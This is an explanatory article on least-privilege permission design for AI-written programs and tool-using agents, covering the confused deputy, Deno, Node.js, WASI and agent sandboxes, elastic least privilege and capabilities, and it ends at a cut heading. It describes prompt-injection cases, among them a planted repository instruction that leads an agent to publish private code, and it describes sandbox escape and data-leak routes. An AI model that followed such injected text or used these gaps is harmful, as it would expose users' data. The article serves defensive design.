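# Least-privilege permission design for AI-generated programs and agents

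## Permissions, authority and code written by AI

Under the computer security principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job needs, and only for as long as the job lasts. Engineers have mostly applied this principle to software that a company writes, tests and ships to many people. Language models now write programs too, often for one person to use briefly. They also run as agents, which carry out a task by issuing one command after another. Neither these programs nor the agents can do much without access to files, network connections and accounts. Permission design covers how much access to each they get, who decides, and how often they must stop to request permission.

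The usual wording of the principle of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program can destroy only what it can access, so restricting its privileges limits the damage from bugs as well as attacks.

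### Permission and authority

Everyday speech does not distinguish clearly between permissions, grants and credentials. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses "permission" to mean one operation on one resource, such as reading a particular file. A grant is a decision that gives one or more permissions, such as a phone owner tapping "Allow" for the photo library. A credential, such as a password, key or token, is what a program presents to use granted permissions.

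Authority is wider than permission. It covers everything a program can cause to happen, directly or through the credentials and tools it can reach. Suppose a script is permitted only to write to one folder, and a separate program copies that folder to a public website every hour. The script has the authority to publish even though it has no permission to do so. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) note that the 1975 principle of least privilege leaves it unclear whether "privilege" means permission or authority, and they argue that anyone trying to limit exposure to attack has to look at authority. Authority is harder to limit because it depends on how the surrounding programs behave. When Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal definitions of both in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, they had to separate current bounds from eventual ones.

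If A is the set of operations that a program can bring about and N is the set that its task needs, then excess authority is A \ N, the operations in A that are not in N. If an operation in N is missing from A, the task fails. Least privilege requires A = N, which is difficult because somebody has to know N, preferably before the program runs.

Programs usually get more permissions than they need. Miller and his co-authors give the example of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and save a score to one file. On the desktop systems of the time, it could do anything its user could, including deleting the user's files and searching the user's email. More recently, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached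 to code repositories), which found that 99.8% were over-privileged. The 1% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because some unused permissions are still needed, such as permission to restore a backup, which goes unused in most months.

Much of this excess is ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. On Unix, a program that calls the function `open()` on a file name presents no credential with the request, which succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. A ten-line script that renames holiday photographs, started from an ordinary terminal, can also read its user's tax returns, copy the keys that log in to other machines, and delete all of these files. The script has these powers because its user does, even though nobody decided that it should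 have them.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Ambient authority causes trouble even when none of the programs involved is malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard illustration, "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The engineers also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file named (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory.

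The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler's licence let it write to that directory, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some people might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would presumably acquire more. The code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

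Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, with no way to specify which one a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and carry the right to use it.

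An agent is more or less a deputy by design. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the component that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. A valid token lets the service authenticate the agent, which means establishing who is calling. It does not settle authorization, which here means whether the user wanted this particular action.

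### Code to run later and agents that act now

AI-generated code reaches a computer in two ways. In the simpler case, a person asks a model for a program, receives a file of code and runs it, perhaps weeks later or every month. By then the model has finished its work and the program is fixed, so someone could in principle read it, or check it with an analysis tool, before deciding what it may access.

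An agent's actions take effect while the model is still working. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The model issues a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next command. A harness, which is ordinary software between the model and the tools, passes along the proposed actions and can refuse them. Because the agent composes its program during the run, nobody can inspect a finished program beforehand.

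Agents and AI-written scripts both break an assumption behind ordinary app permissions, that a developer who knows the code chooses what to request. On Android, as Christodorescu and colleagues recount, the developer picks from a set of permissions that the operating system offers and presents the selection to the user. The app does a fixed range of things, and an analyst can compare its code with the list. An agent has no such developer, only a request in ordinary language. A model that writes a script has no lasting responsibility for the code. The person running the script can't always take the developer's place, because people often ask for a script when they cannot write one, and someone who cannot write a script usually cannot audit one either.

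The permissions an agent needs also change from task to task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is finished. The agent has to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it needs access to nothing else in the user's GitLab session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. Nobody could have specified either set before hearing the request. Wiping the agent's memory between the two tasks and starting with a new policy would be secure, but it would discard context that the agent may still need.

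Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in a web page, file or tool result as an instruction. Attacks that pass off data as code are an old problem in computing, but Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, observe that language models blur the line between the two further because text drives their planning. The vulnerability is hard to remove because agents need to change their plans in response to what they read. An agent summarising issue 745, for example, may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly read both. An injected instruction changes the agent's plan in the same way, but its author is hostile. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing where text came from. Training a model to resist injection makes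 attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out, because an attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate check gets wrong.

A script that calls no model while it runs is safe from prompt injection at that stage, but the model that wrote it may have been compromised if it read a doctored web page while writing the code.

Two standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and OAuth, determine how much an injected instruction can achieve. MCP defines how agents discover and call tools. A tool server is a program that offers these tools, and it often holds the credentials they use. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. OAuth lets a user authorize a program to act on their account at another service without giving it the password. The service issues a token whose scopes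 define which kinds of action it covers.

A token's scope can give an agent far more access than its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues report that an agent connecting through GitHub's MCP server with a `repo`-scoped token can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. In an attack they cite, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented the attack, but the agent could not have used it to repair a failing build, which requires writing code and might be the user's next task.

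### A folder of receipts

A much smaller job shows the same problem without the institutional detail. Someone has a folder of receipts in several currencies and wants one spreadsheet of expenses in a single currency. A model writes a program that reads the receipts, fetches exchange rates from one website and writes the spreadsheet. This is everything the program needs:

- to list and read the files in the receipts folder, without changing or deleting them;
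- to send requests to the one exchange-rate site and read the replies;
- to create one spreadsheet file, in one place, and write to it;
- to read the installed software it runs on, such as its programming language's libraries.

The program needs the first three only until the run ends. It doesn't need the rest of the home folder, any other website, email, saved passwords, or the ability to start other programs. But when run from a terminal in the usual way, it gets nearly all of these.

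Limiting the program to what is on the list would narrow the range of damage it could do, but would not make it harmless. It could still get the totals wrong. A malicious version could also leak the text of a receipt by putting it in the address of a request to the exchange-rate site, because requests send data as well as fetch it.

The permissions a program needs also depend on how the user tells it which files to work on. *The Structure of Authority* illustrates this with two Unix commands. To copy a file, `cp` receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file someone might name. When `cat` does the same copy, the command shell opens both files and passes it the open connections, so `cat` needs no further access. In practice both run with all of their user's authority, but only `cat` could do its job with less. Similarly, a receipts program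 could run with less authority if it received an opened folder instead of the folder's name.

When an agent does the same job, the list of actions it needs changes as it works. One receipt is a photograph, so the agent needs a text-recognition tool that nobody mentioned. Another is in a currency that the exchange-rate site does not cover. A third might contain small print instructing AI assistants to email the whole folder to a stranger. All three can look the same from inside the harness, because each time the model proposes an action that was not on the original list.

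### Harm, completion and burden

Any way of granting this access should be judged by the harm it prevents, the tasks that still get completed, and the demands it makes on the user. Preventing harm would be easy if it were the only goal. Zhang and colleagues repeat Robert Morris's rules for computer security, which are not to own a computer, power it on or use it. They test their own design for both harm and task completion, measuring useful work in normal conditions, useful work under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. They don't measure the burden on the user, but they address it through another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, which holds that security mechanisms should not make a person's work much harder.

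The burden of answering permission requests should be measured separately because it affects the other two measurements. One broad grant lets the receipts program finish without asking the user anything, but it prevents almost no harm. Asking about each file protects more in theory, but forty receipts then require forty questions. *The Structure of Authority* described adding authority piece by piece as "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". People pay less attention as the number of requests grows (permission fatigue), so a safeguard that relies on their answers prevents less harm than intended.

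No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Analysis of a design can establish whether it supports a permission such as "this folder, read-only", but not whether anybody will choose it. Benchmarks count completed tasks and blocked attacks, usually on tasks that researchers invented and with no person in the loop. Records from deployed agents show how often users clicked "Allow", but rarely whether they should have. In an experiment with a planted bad request, the researcher knows the right answer, but participants are seldom risking their own files. Interviews provide the reasons people give for their choices. Incident reports document actual harm, but not how often the same setup did no damage.

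## What per-application grants can express in a sandbox

A per-application grant is one permission decision that covers a whole program, including all the code inside it and every task it carries out. A sandbox can enforce the grant by blocking all other access. How much excess authority the program still has depends on what the person making the grant can specify, which might be a kind of access, a folder, a website or something finer.

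### The receipts program under Deno

Deno is a runtime, meaning software that runs other programs, in this case ones written in JavaScript or TypeScript. Under Deno, a program starts with no access to files, the network or other programs, and the user grants access with flags on the command line. A user in a hurry might give the receipts program blanket access of each kind it needs:

```
deno run --allow-read --allow-write --allow-net receipts.ts
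```

The program still can't start other programs, but it can read any file its user can read and send the contents to any website. It can also write to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that many terminals run when they open. Commands added there would run outside Deno the next time the user opened a terminal, so permission to write anywhere effectively lets the program run almost anything.

The same flags accept paths and hosts, which lets the user specify one folder, one file and one site:

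```
deno run --allow-read=receipts --allow-write=expenses.csv \
         --allow-net=rates.example receipts.ts
```

| Operation | Blanket flags | Narrowed flags |
|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read tax returns or saved login keys | Allowed | Blocked |
| Overwrite photographs or `.bashrc` | Allowed | Blocked |
| Contact any website | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send receipt text to the exchange-rate site | Allowed | Allowed |
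| Start another program | Blocked | Blocked |

The program's libraries need no flag, because Deno loads the modules named in ordinary import statements without checking permissions.

The narrowed grant removes most of the excess authority, but it cannot stop receipt text from going to the exchange-rate site. According to Deno's *Permissions*, the network flag takes a host and, optionally, a port. The grant therefore allows both a request for the dollar rate on 3 March and a request with a receipt's text in its URL. The risk depends on who can read the requests. An attacker who does not control the exchange-rate site gains little from text in its logs, but could collect the text if the permitted host let anyone open an account and store data there.

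The grant also applies equally to all parts of the program. Suppose one library reads PDF receipts and needs no network access, while another fetches exchange rates and needs no access to the receipts. In Deno, all modules on the same thread have the same permissions, so a malicious update to either library could read the receipts and send them out. Deno recommends moving untrusted code into a web worker, a separate thread with fewer permissions, so someone has to divide up the program.

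Some gaps are easy to miss because the command looks specific. If the receipts folder already contains a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) to a folder of tax returns, the program can read the returns, because Deno checks only the link's own location. The narrowed program cannot create such a link, which would require unrestricted read and write access. Deno also lets programs load code from a default list of public registries without a network flag. Deno's developers do not expect those hosts to let programs leak data through the web addresses they request, and the `--cached-only` flag prevents a program from loading further code.

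### The same job under Node.js and WASI

Node.js, an older JavaScript runtime, gives programs full access unless the user starts it with the `--permission` flag. Node.js' *Permissions* describes this feature as a "seat belt" for trusted code and says it offers no guarantee against malicious code. The flag would still help with a script that tries to delete the wrong folder by mistake, and such mistakes are probably a more common problem with AI-written programs than malice. It would not reliably stop a script that a compromised model wrote to steal files.

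The disclaimer is there because the permission checks have gaps. Node.js follows symbolic links out of permitted folders. Code can bypass the checks by using files that the process already has open, and a restricted program can make another Node.js process running under the same account open its debugging interface. The controls are also uneven, since file permissions in the sample configuration list particular folders, while network access is a single setting with the value "true".

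Node.js also has an audit mode, which allows every operation and reports those that the permission model would have blocked. This helps users find out what a program needs before they restrict it. It suits a company testing its own software better than someone with an untrusted script, because the script has full access during the test. The report also covers only what the program did during the test. If none of the test receipts was a photograph, the report would not show that the program sometimes needs a text-recognition tool.

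The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) gives programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable code format, a standard way to reach files and networks. According to WASI's *Security*, a program starts with no access and can use only what its runtime provides. In WASI's first version, this mostly meant directories that the runtime opened before the program started. WASI's *path resolution* requires every file request to be relative to one of these directories. It forbids absolute paths and paths that leave the directory, even briefly. Each open directory works as a capability, whereas an ordinary Unix program relies on ambient authority.

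Later versions of WASI also make it easier to check a program before running it. Each program, called a component, lists the kinds of access it uses as separate imports, which anyone can inspect in the compiled file. A component that doesn't import networking cannot open a connection.

These protections depend on the runtime. Wasmtime is a widely used WebAssembly runtime, and its *What is considered a security vulnerability?* classifies file access outside the provided directories as a security vulnerability. Node.js can also run WASI programs, but its *WebAssembly System Interface (WASI)* warns against relying on Node.js to run untrusted code, because it lacks the full file protections of some other runtimes.

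A runtime may also support a restriction that its users cannot easily select. The Wasmtime library can mark each directory as read-only or read-write, but in November 2024 the command-line tool gave programs write access to any directory they were granted, and a user asked for a read-only option (Bytecode Alliance, 2024). Julia's *JLSEC 2026 1368* (2026) describes a flaw in the read-only setting that let programs overwrite read-only files by renaming files or creating hard links, which are additional names for the same file. Wasmtime's developers have since fixed the flaw.

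### Operating-system sandboxes for coding agents

Deno can restrict only the code it runs. A coding agent also starts compilers, package managers and other installed software, so its sandbox needs to cover those too. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes sandboxes that share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, from virtual machines, which have their own. Hostile code has to escape the virtual machine before it can attack the host.

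Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a shared-kernel sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, it uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux tool that starts programs with restricted access. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox that forwards connections only to approved hosts. By default, commands can read nearly everything on the computer but can write only inside the working folder. Programs that a command starts have the same limits. Because commands inside these limits can run without approval, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

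Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent free of one limit can get around the other. With only file limits, an agent that can read a user's login keys can send them to an attacker. With only network limits, it can add a command to `.bashrc`, and the user's next terminal session will run that command outside the sandbox with full network access. The default settings leave many files readable, so they depend heavily on the network limit. A user can narrow read access by blocking reads from the home folder and then allowing reads from the project folder.

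The network limit also has gaps. The proxy checks the name of the requested host but does not decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic warns that programs may be able to reach other hosts by disguising their requests. It also warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leak. Anyone can create a GitHub account, so data sent to an approved domain may still reach an attacker.

The shell sandbox also leaves out much of the agent. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that users configure to run automatically) run outside it. An MCP server that holds a GitHub token could therefore publish a private repository while every shell command stayed within its limits. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine brings local MCP servers inside the boundary, but the server can still publish the repository if the token is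 also inside and the boundary allows connections to GitHub.

Users can also let commands run outside the sandbox. Docker, for example, does not work inside it, so Anthropic suggests adding Docker commands to a list of exceptions. When the sandbox blocks another command, the agent may request the user's permission to run it outside. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code displays a warning and by default runs commands without it. An administrator can change both settings, so that the agent stops when the sandbox is unavailable and only commands on the exception list can run outside it.

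A proxy that interprets the requests it handles can enforce a narrower grant than a list of approved hosts can. Anthropic explains that in the cloud version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains a limited credential, while the user's real GitHub token stays outside. Before adding the real token, the proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, including whether it is pushing to the configured branch. This allows a grant such as "push to this branch", but somebody has to write the checks for each service.

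### Why permission to run an interpreter is so broad

Permission to run a named program with any input includes every operation that some input could make the program carry out. For a program that prints the date, this is very little. Python can take any Python program as input, so without further restrictions, permission to run it includes nearly everything the user's account can do. The same is true of a shell such as `bash`.

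Deno treats `--allow-run`, the flag that lets a program start others, as equivalent to full access when someone is deciding whether to trust code, because Deno's restrictions do not apply to programs started this way. Even `--allow-run=deno` is unsafe, because the restricted program can start another copy of Deno with `--allow-all`. Native libraries cause a similar problem, because Deno enforces its permissions in the JavaScript layer and compiled code can call the operating system directly.

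Allowing only a harmless program is safer, if the caller cannot change it. Code that can write to the folder containing an allowed program can replace that program with its own. An allowed program may also run other code as part of its normal work. Git, for instance, runs scripts called hooks when someone commits or merges changes. Anthropic's runtime for sandboxing a whole agent blocks writes to the project's main hooks folder. On Linux, however, it builds its list of blocked locations at launch, so the list doesn't cover repositories the agent creates later.

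Operating-system sandboxes limit the damage an interpreter can do because interpreters started inside them inherit the same restrictions. Python running inside Claude Code's shell sandbox can execute any code it receives, but it cannot write outside the permitted folders. Outside the sandbox, an agent rule that approves every command beginning with `python` would give the agent nearly all of the user's authority, although the rule names only one program.

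### One grant for many tasks

The user can fit a grant fairly closely to the receipts program because it does one job. A general-purpose agent does many jobs, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that a single set of permissions that covers all of them will often exceed what any one job needs.

Let Nᵢ be the set of operations that task i needs. A grant that supports all n tasks must include the union N₁ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ. During task i, the excess authority is everything in that union except Nᵢ. Adding another task can increase this excess but never reduce it.

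Suppose an agent has ten tasks that need five operations each, and one grant must cover them all. If every task needs the same five operations, there is no excess. If the tasks share three operations and each needs two of its own, the grant must contain 3 + (10 × 2) = 23 operations, of which 18 are unnecessary during any given task. If the tasks share no operations, the grant must contain 50, with 45 unnecessary during any given task. The excess therefore depends on how varied the tasks are, and repeating the same task does not increase it.

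The broad GitHub token described earlier covers about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. If the user has 30 repositories, and we assume for simplicity that every tool works on each of them, the token allows 40 × 30 = 1,200 combinations of tool and repository, including 16 × 30 = 480 that can write. Summarising the issues in one repository needs two read operations, so the other 1,198 combinations are excess.

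Restricting the token to one repository leaves 40 combinations. Restricting it to read access across all 30 repositories leaves 24 × 30 = 720. Applying both restrictions leaves 24, still twelve times what the task requires but a small fraction of the original grant.

### Private data, untrusted text and an outward channel

The number of operations a grant allows shows how broad it is, but can be a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A leak like the GitHub one described earlier needs only three of the 1,200 combinations: reading the malicious public issue, reading the private code, and opening a pull request (a proposed code change) that publishes it. A read-only token for all 30 repositories allows far more operations, but an agent with that token can't publish anything on GitHub and would need another outward channel, such as a web browser, to leak the code.

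The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". Meta's Agents Rule of Two is meant to prevent a similar combination. In the version that Parkinson and colleagues adopt, an agent may have at most two of these three in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something.

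Enforcing this rule requires a record of what has already happened. After an agent reads private code and gives up access to it, the code is still in its context, the text available to the model. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep the "sensitive data" label on the session until someone discards the context.

Deno's flags cannot express this kind of rule, because each one applies regardless of what the program has already done. A program can give up its network access before reading private files, but a malicious program won't. Deno also lets advanced users send every permission check to a separate program called a permission broker. An organisation could write a broker that refused network access after the first private read. But a broker replaces the flags, so it would also have to decide every other permission request.

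An agent doing the receipts job has all three dangerous elements even under the narrowed grant. Receipts contain private information, some of their text may come from a stranger, and the exchange-rate site provides an outward channel. Dividing the job into two scripts separates these elements using only ordinary flags:

```
deno run --allow-net=rates.example --allow-write=rates.json fetch.ts
deno run --cached-only --allow-read=receipts,rates.json \
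         --allow-write=expenses.csv convert.ts
```

`fetch.ts` uses the network but never reads a receipt, and the program that reads receipts cannot contact the exchange-rate site. Because `fetch.ts` has no information about which currencies and dates the receipts contain, it has to download a full table of rates. Downloading all the data is easy for exchange rates but would be impractical for a job that has to look up each customer in a large online database.

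### The case for coarse grants

Per-application grants require very little from the user. Someone running the receipts program chooses three flags once. Deno lists simplicity among the aims of its security model. This is a sensible aim because a person who misunderstands a detailed policy may grant more access than intended.

Coarse grants are also simple to enforce because the sandbox compares a requested path or host with a list, without having to infer what the user meant. An injected instruction may change what an agent tries to do, but it does not affect that comparison. A system that fits permissions to each task has to predict what the task requires, and a wrong prediction can block necessary work or allow too much.

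Compatibility with existing software is another reason to keep per-application grants. Most command-line tools can run unchanged under Seatbelt or bubblewrap and receive an error when they attempt something forbidden, whereas a design that hands each component only the files it needs may require developers to rewrite the program. A finer system that takes more effort to set up could also easily protect fewer people. In an informal survey by Prasakis that included 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox, though the exact percentage means little because the sample came largely from the author's own networks.

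A coarse grant is easiest to justify when a program always does much the same thing. A nightly backup program needs broad read access every night, so changing its permissions between runs would remove little unneeded access. An agent that edits code in the morning and answers email in the afternoon benefits much more from permissions that change with its task.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a compromise in which the owner approves a broad set of permissions but the agent holds only a small part of it at a time. The agent starts with a *baseline* and can request more within an *envelope* set by its owner. A *ceiling* forbids dangerous combinations, such as all three elements of the Rule of Two. Additional permissions come as *leases* that expire automatically, and the agent can return them early.

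Each lease also draws on a budget, which refills over time. In the paper's example, read access has a power of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The system multiplies the total power of the leases by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination already present in the session. Under the Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are. With all three, the multiplier would be infinite, and the system refuses the request whatever the budget.

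Suppose an agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository. Public issues count as untrusted input, so the session starts with one element and a multiplier of 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds an outward channel, which raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Requesting both for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

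The agent could instead read the code for six minutes before requesting write access. A surcharge for repeated requests raises the combined rate to about 14 units a minute. If the agent finishes the repair in another six minutes and gives up both permissions, the total is (6 × 1.5) + (6 × 14) = 93 units. Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions promptly, since requesting both at the start and returning them after 12 minutes would total 144 units.

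Parkinson and colleagues also work through an attack in which a malicious issue contains instructions for an agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it from adding a ninth. The ceiling blocks publication even after the read permissions have expired, because the session still carries the label for sensitive data. The budget limits how much the agent can collect, but eight repositories could contain many secrets, and a leak through an unmonitored channel might take only seconds.

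The authors have not tested the proposal on real agents. They chose the numbers to illustrate the design and say that their short simulation is not an empirical result. The protections assume that every route to a resource passes through the component that issues permissions, so an MCP server with its own unrestricted token would bypass them. Some legitimate work would also need special approval, such as moving private code into a public repository after reading public issues.

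It is also uncertain whether seeing the price would lead a model to choose less access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest an experiment with four groups of agents. One group would receive no price information, one an instruction to prefer less access, one visible prices, and one visible prices with an enforced budget. If visible prices made no difference by themselves, any benefit would have to come from enforcement.

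## How capability systems give generated code less authority

Under Deno, a program can try to open any file by name, and the runtime checks the name against the user's flags. In a capability system, a program cannot even try to open a file unless it holds a reference to that file. The reference both identifies the file and carries the right to use it. A program's authority is therefore whatever it can do with the references it holds, including any others it can obtain through them.

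### How code obtains a capability

The idea dates from the 1960s. *Early Capability Architectures* lists the instructions of one early design, in which each running computation had its own list of capabilities, called a C-list. One instruction copied a capability into a subordinate's C-list with specified access rights, and another deleted the copy. A program referred to each capability by its position on the list, so it could not name anything that wasn't on it.

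Most later systems follow the object-capability model, in which capabilities are ordinary references between the objects of a running program. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) presents a framework for letting separately written programs cooperate without damaging each other. According to *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from the code-security company Semgrep, an object can get a reference in three ways: it can create the resource itself, receive the reference from another object, or start out with it. The language must also stop code from forging a reference, for example by guessing a memory address.

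Most operating systems instead use access control lists, which record who may use each resource. Miller and colleagues point out that a program then needs a separate way to name the resource, such as a file path, and the system has to decide whose authority applies to that name. The lists also have to name whoever gets access, which pushes designers towards broad, stable categories such as user accounts. Capability systems can treat each running program, or each object inside it, separately, so a single run of a PDF reader can have less access than the surrounding program without needing its own user account.

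Tymshare's compiler took a file name from a user and opened the file with its own authority. A capability prevents this problem by combining the file's name with the right to use it, so the compiler doesn't have to work out whose authority applies. In the capability version that Semgrep describes, the operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it one for the output file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler.

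An agent can still misuse a capability it holds legitimately. Suppose a user gives an agent one capability for reading email and another for sending it. A malicious message could lead the agent to send private text to a stranger. *AgentCap* (2026) makes a similar point about payments, where the user may have wanted a payment but an attacker supplied the recipient.

A program that holds a capability can pass it to another program, but Miller and colleagues argue that it can do so only through an existing connection. If Alice, Bob and Carol are objects, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has references to both. Whoever sets up the program can keep Bob from getting access to Carol by leaving him unconnected to anything that could supply it. Miller and colleagues were replying to critics who argued that capabilities were impossible to contain, and that every program receiving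 one therefore had to be trustworthy.

### Attenuation and revocation

Attenuation means making a weaker capability from a stronger one and passing on only the weaker one. Someone with full access to a folder can write a wrapper object that offers only `list` and `read`, and hand over the wrapper. The recipient can call those two methods but cannot access the folder directly, as long as the language keeps an object's internal references private.

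A wrapper can also provide a capability that no standard permission describes. In one of Semgrep's examples, a wrapper combines a camera, a location sensor, a clock and a signing key to produce signed photographs that record the time and location. A program that receives the wrapper can get a signed photograph but not the raw camera feed or the key.

Revocation uses wrappers too. Miller and colleagues describe a pair of forwarding objects, F and R. To give Bob access to Carol that she can later revoke, Alice gives him F and keeps R. Bob's messages to F pass through R to Carol until Alice uses R to stop the forwarding. F then stops working for Bob and for anyone he passed it to, so Alice doesn't need to know who has it.

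Researchers had claimed to have proven that capability systems could not revoke access. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace this mistake to analyses that considered only the arrangement of access rights. Such analyses miss the forwarder because it revokes access through its behavior, by no longer passing messages on. Revocation stops Bob from reading more data, but it cannot erase what he has already copied.

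### The receipts program with three capabilities

The receipts program can take everything it needs as arguments:

```
async function makeExpenses(receipts, rateOn, report) {
  const rows = [];
  for (const file of await receipts.list()) {
    const r = parseReceipt(await receipts.read(file));
    rows.push([r.date, r.amount * await rateOn(r.currency, r.date)]);
  }
  await report.write(toCsv(rows));
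}
```

Here `receipts` is a read-only folder, `report` is one writable file, and `rateOn` is a function that accepts a currency and a date. A separate launcher, which the user has to trust, creates all three. Its exchange-rate function might look like this:

```
const rateOn = async (currency, date) => {
  const c = String(currency), d = String(date);
  if (!CURRENCIES.has(c) || !isRecentDate(d)) throw new Error("refused");
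  const reply = await fetch(`https://rates.example/${d}/${c}`);
  return Number(await reply.text());
};
```

The second line copies both arguments into plain strings before checking them. Without it, malicious code could pass an object that produces a valid date during the check but a line from a receipt when the launcher builds the web address. Such mistakes in a capability's code are easy to make, and they can let a program do more than the capability was meant to allow.

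Assume for now that the program has no other way to reach files or the network. Malicious code in it could then do the following, compared with the same code under Deno's narrowed flags:

| Attempt | Narrowed flags | Three capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Send a whole receipt to the exchange-rate site | Possible in one request | Limited to about 19 bits per request |
| Read tax returns through a link already in the receipts folder | Possible | Blocked if the folder object refuses links |
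| Use a malicious PDF library to collect all the receipts | Possible | Blocked if the library gets one receipt at a time |
| Write false totals | Possible | Possible |
| Put a harmful formula in the spreadsheet | Possible | Possible |

The figure of 19 bits holds if `rateOn` accepts 170 currencies and any date in the past ten years. That allows about 170 × 3,650 = 620,500 different requests, so each request can convey log₂(620,500) ≈ 19.2 bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so malicious code could use three requests to leak one to anyone able to read the site's logs.

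If the launcher allowed only 40 requests, one for each receipt, the program could send at most about 770 bits, or 96 bytes, not counting anything it conveyed through timing. If the launcher also accepted only 30 currencies and one year of dates, the maximum would fall to about 67 bytes. Limiting the number of requests is more effective, because halving it halves the maximum leak, while halving the number of dates saves only one bit per request. The launcher could also close this channel without changing `makeExpenses` by downloading the full table of rates first, as `fetch.ts` did.

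The spreadsheet remains a problem because the program can write anything in it. A formula could put receipt text into a web link, which would leak the text when the user clicked it. The leak would happen in the spreadsheet software, where neither design's network limit applies. Giving the program a function that accepts only a date and a number, instead of the writable file, would prevent it.

For a short script with one job, the narrowed flags remove most of the excess authority, and writing a careful launcher takes more effort than typing three flags. Capabilities have a larger advantage in a program with many libraries, because each library can receive different ones. The script's untrusted author must not also write the launcher, because a compromised model that writes both can give the script too much authority.

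### Letting the choice of a file grant access

A file picker lets the user choose which folder the launcher should open, without a separate permission prompt. When the program asks for a folder, a trusted part of the system, which capability designers call a powerbox, displays the picker. The picker can access all the user's files, but the program receives access only to the folder the user selects. On a traditional desktop, choosing a file grants no new access, because the picker only returns a name to a program that could already open all the user's files.

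Roesner and colleagues extended this approach to other resources in 2012, calling it user-driven access control. In their design, an app can include a camera button that the operating system draws and controls. Pressing the button takes the picture and gives the app the access it needs to do so. The system has to prevent the app from covering or disguising the button, because otherwise a click would reveal little about what the user wanted.

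The receipts program suits this approach fairly well. Its user would have to choose a folder and a place to save the spreadsheet anyway, so those two choices can grant access without adding work. Access to exchange rates is harder to grant this way, since people do not normally select a web server when they want a currency conversion. Somebody else has to choose the site and write `rateOn`.

Agents weaken the link between selecting a file and granting access to it. Someone who attaches a folder to a request has identified it exactly. If they ask for "the receipts from my Berlin trip", a program has to search for the files, which requires access to more than those receipts. An agent that runs overnight may also need another file when nobody is there to select it.

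### Removing ambient authority

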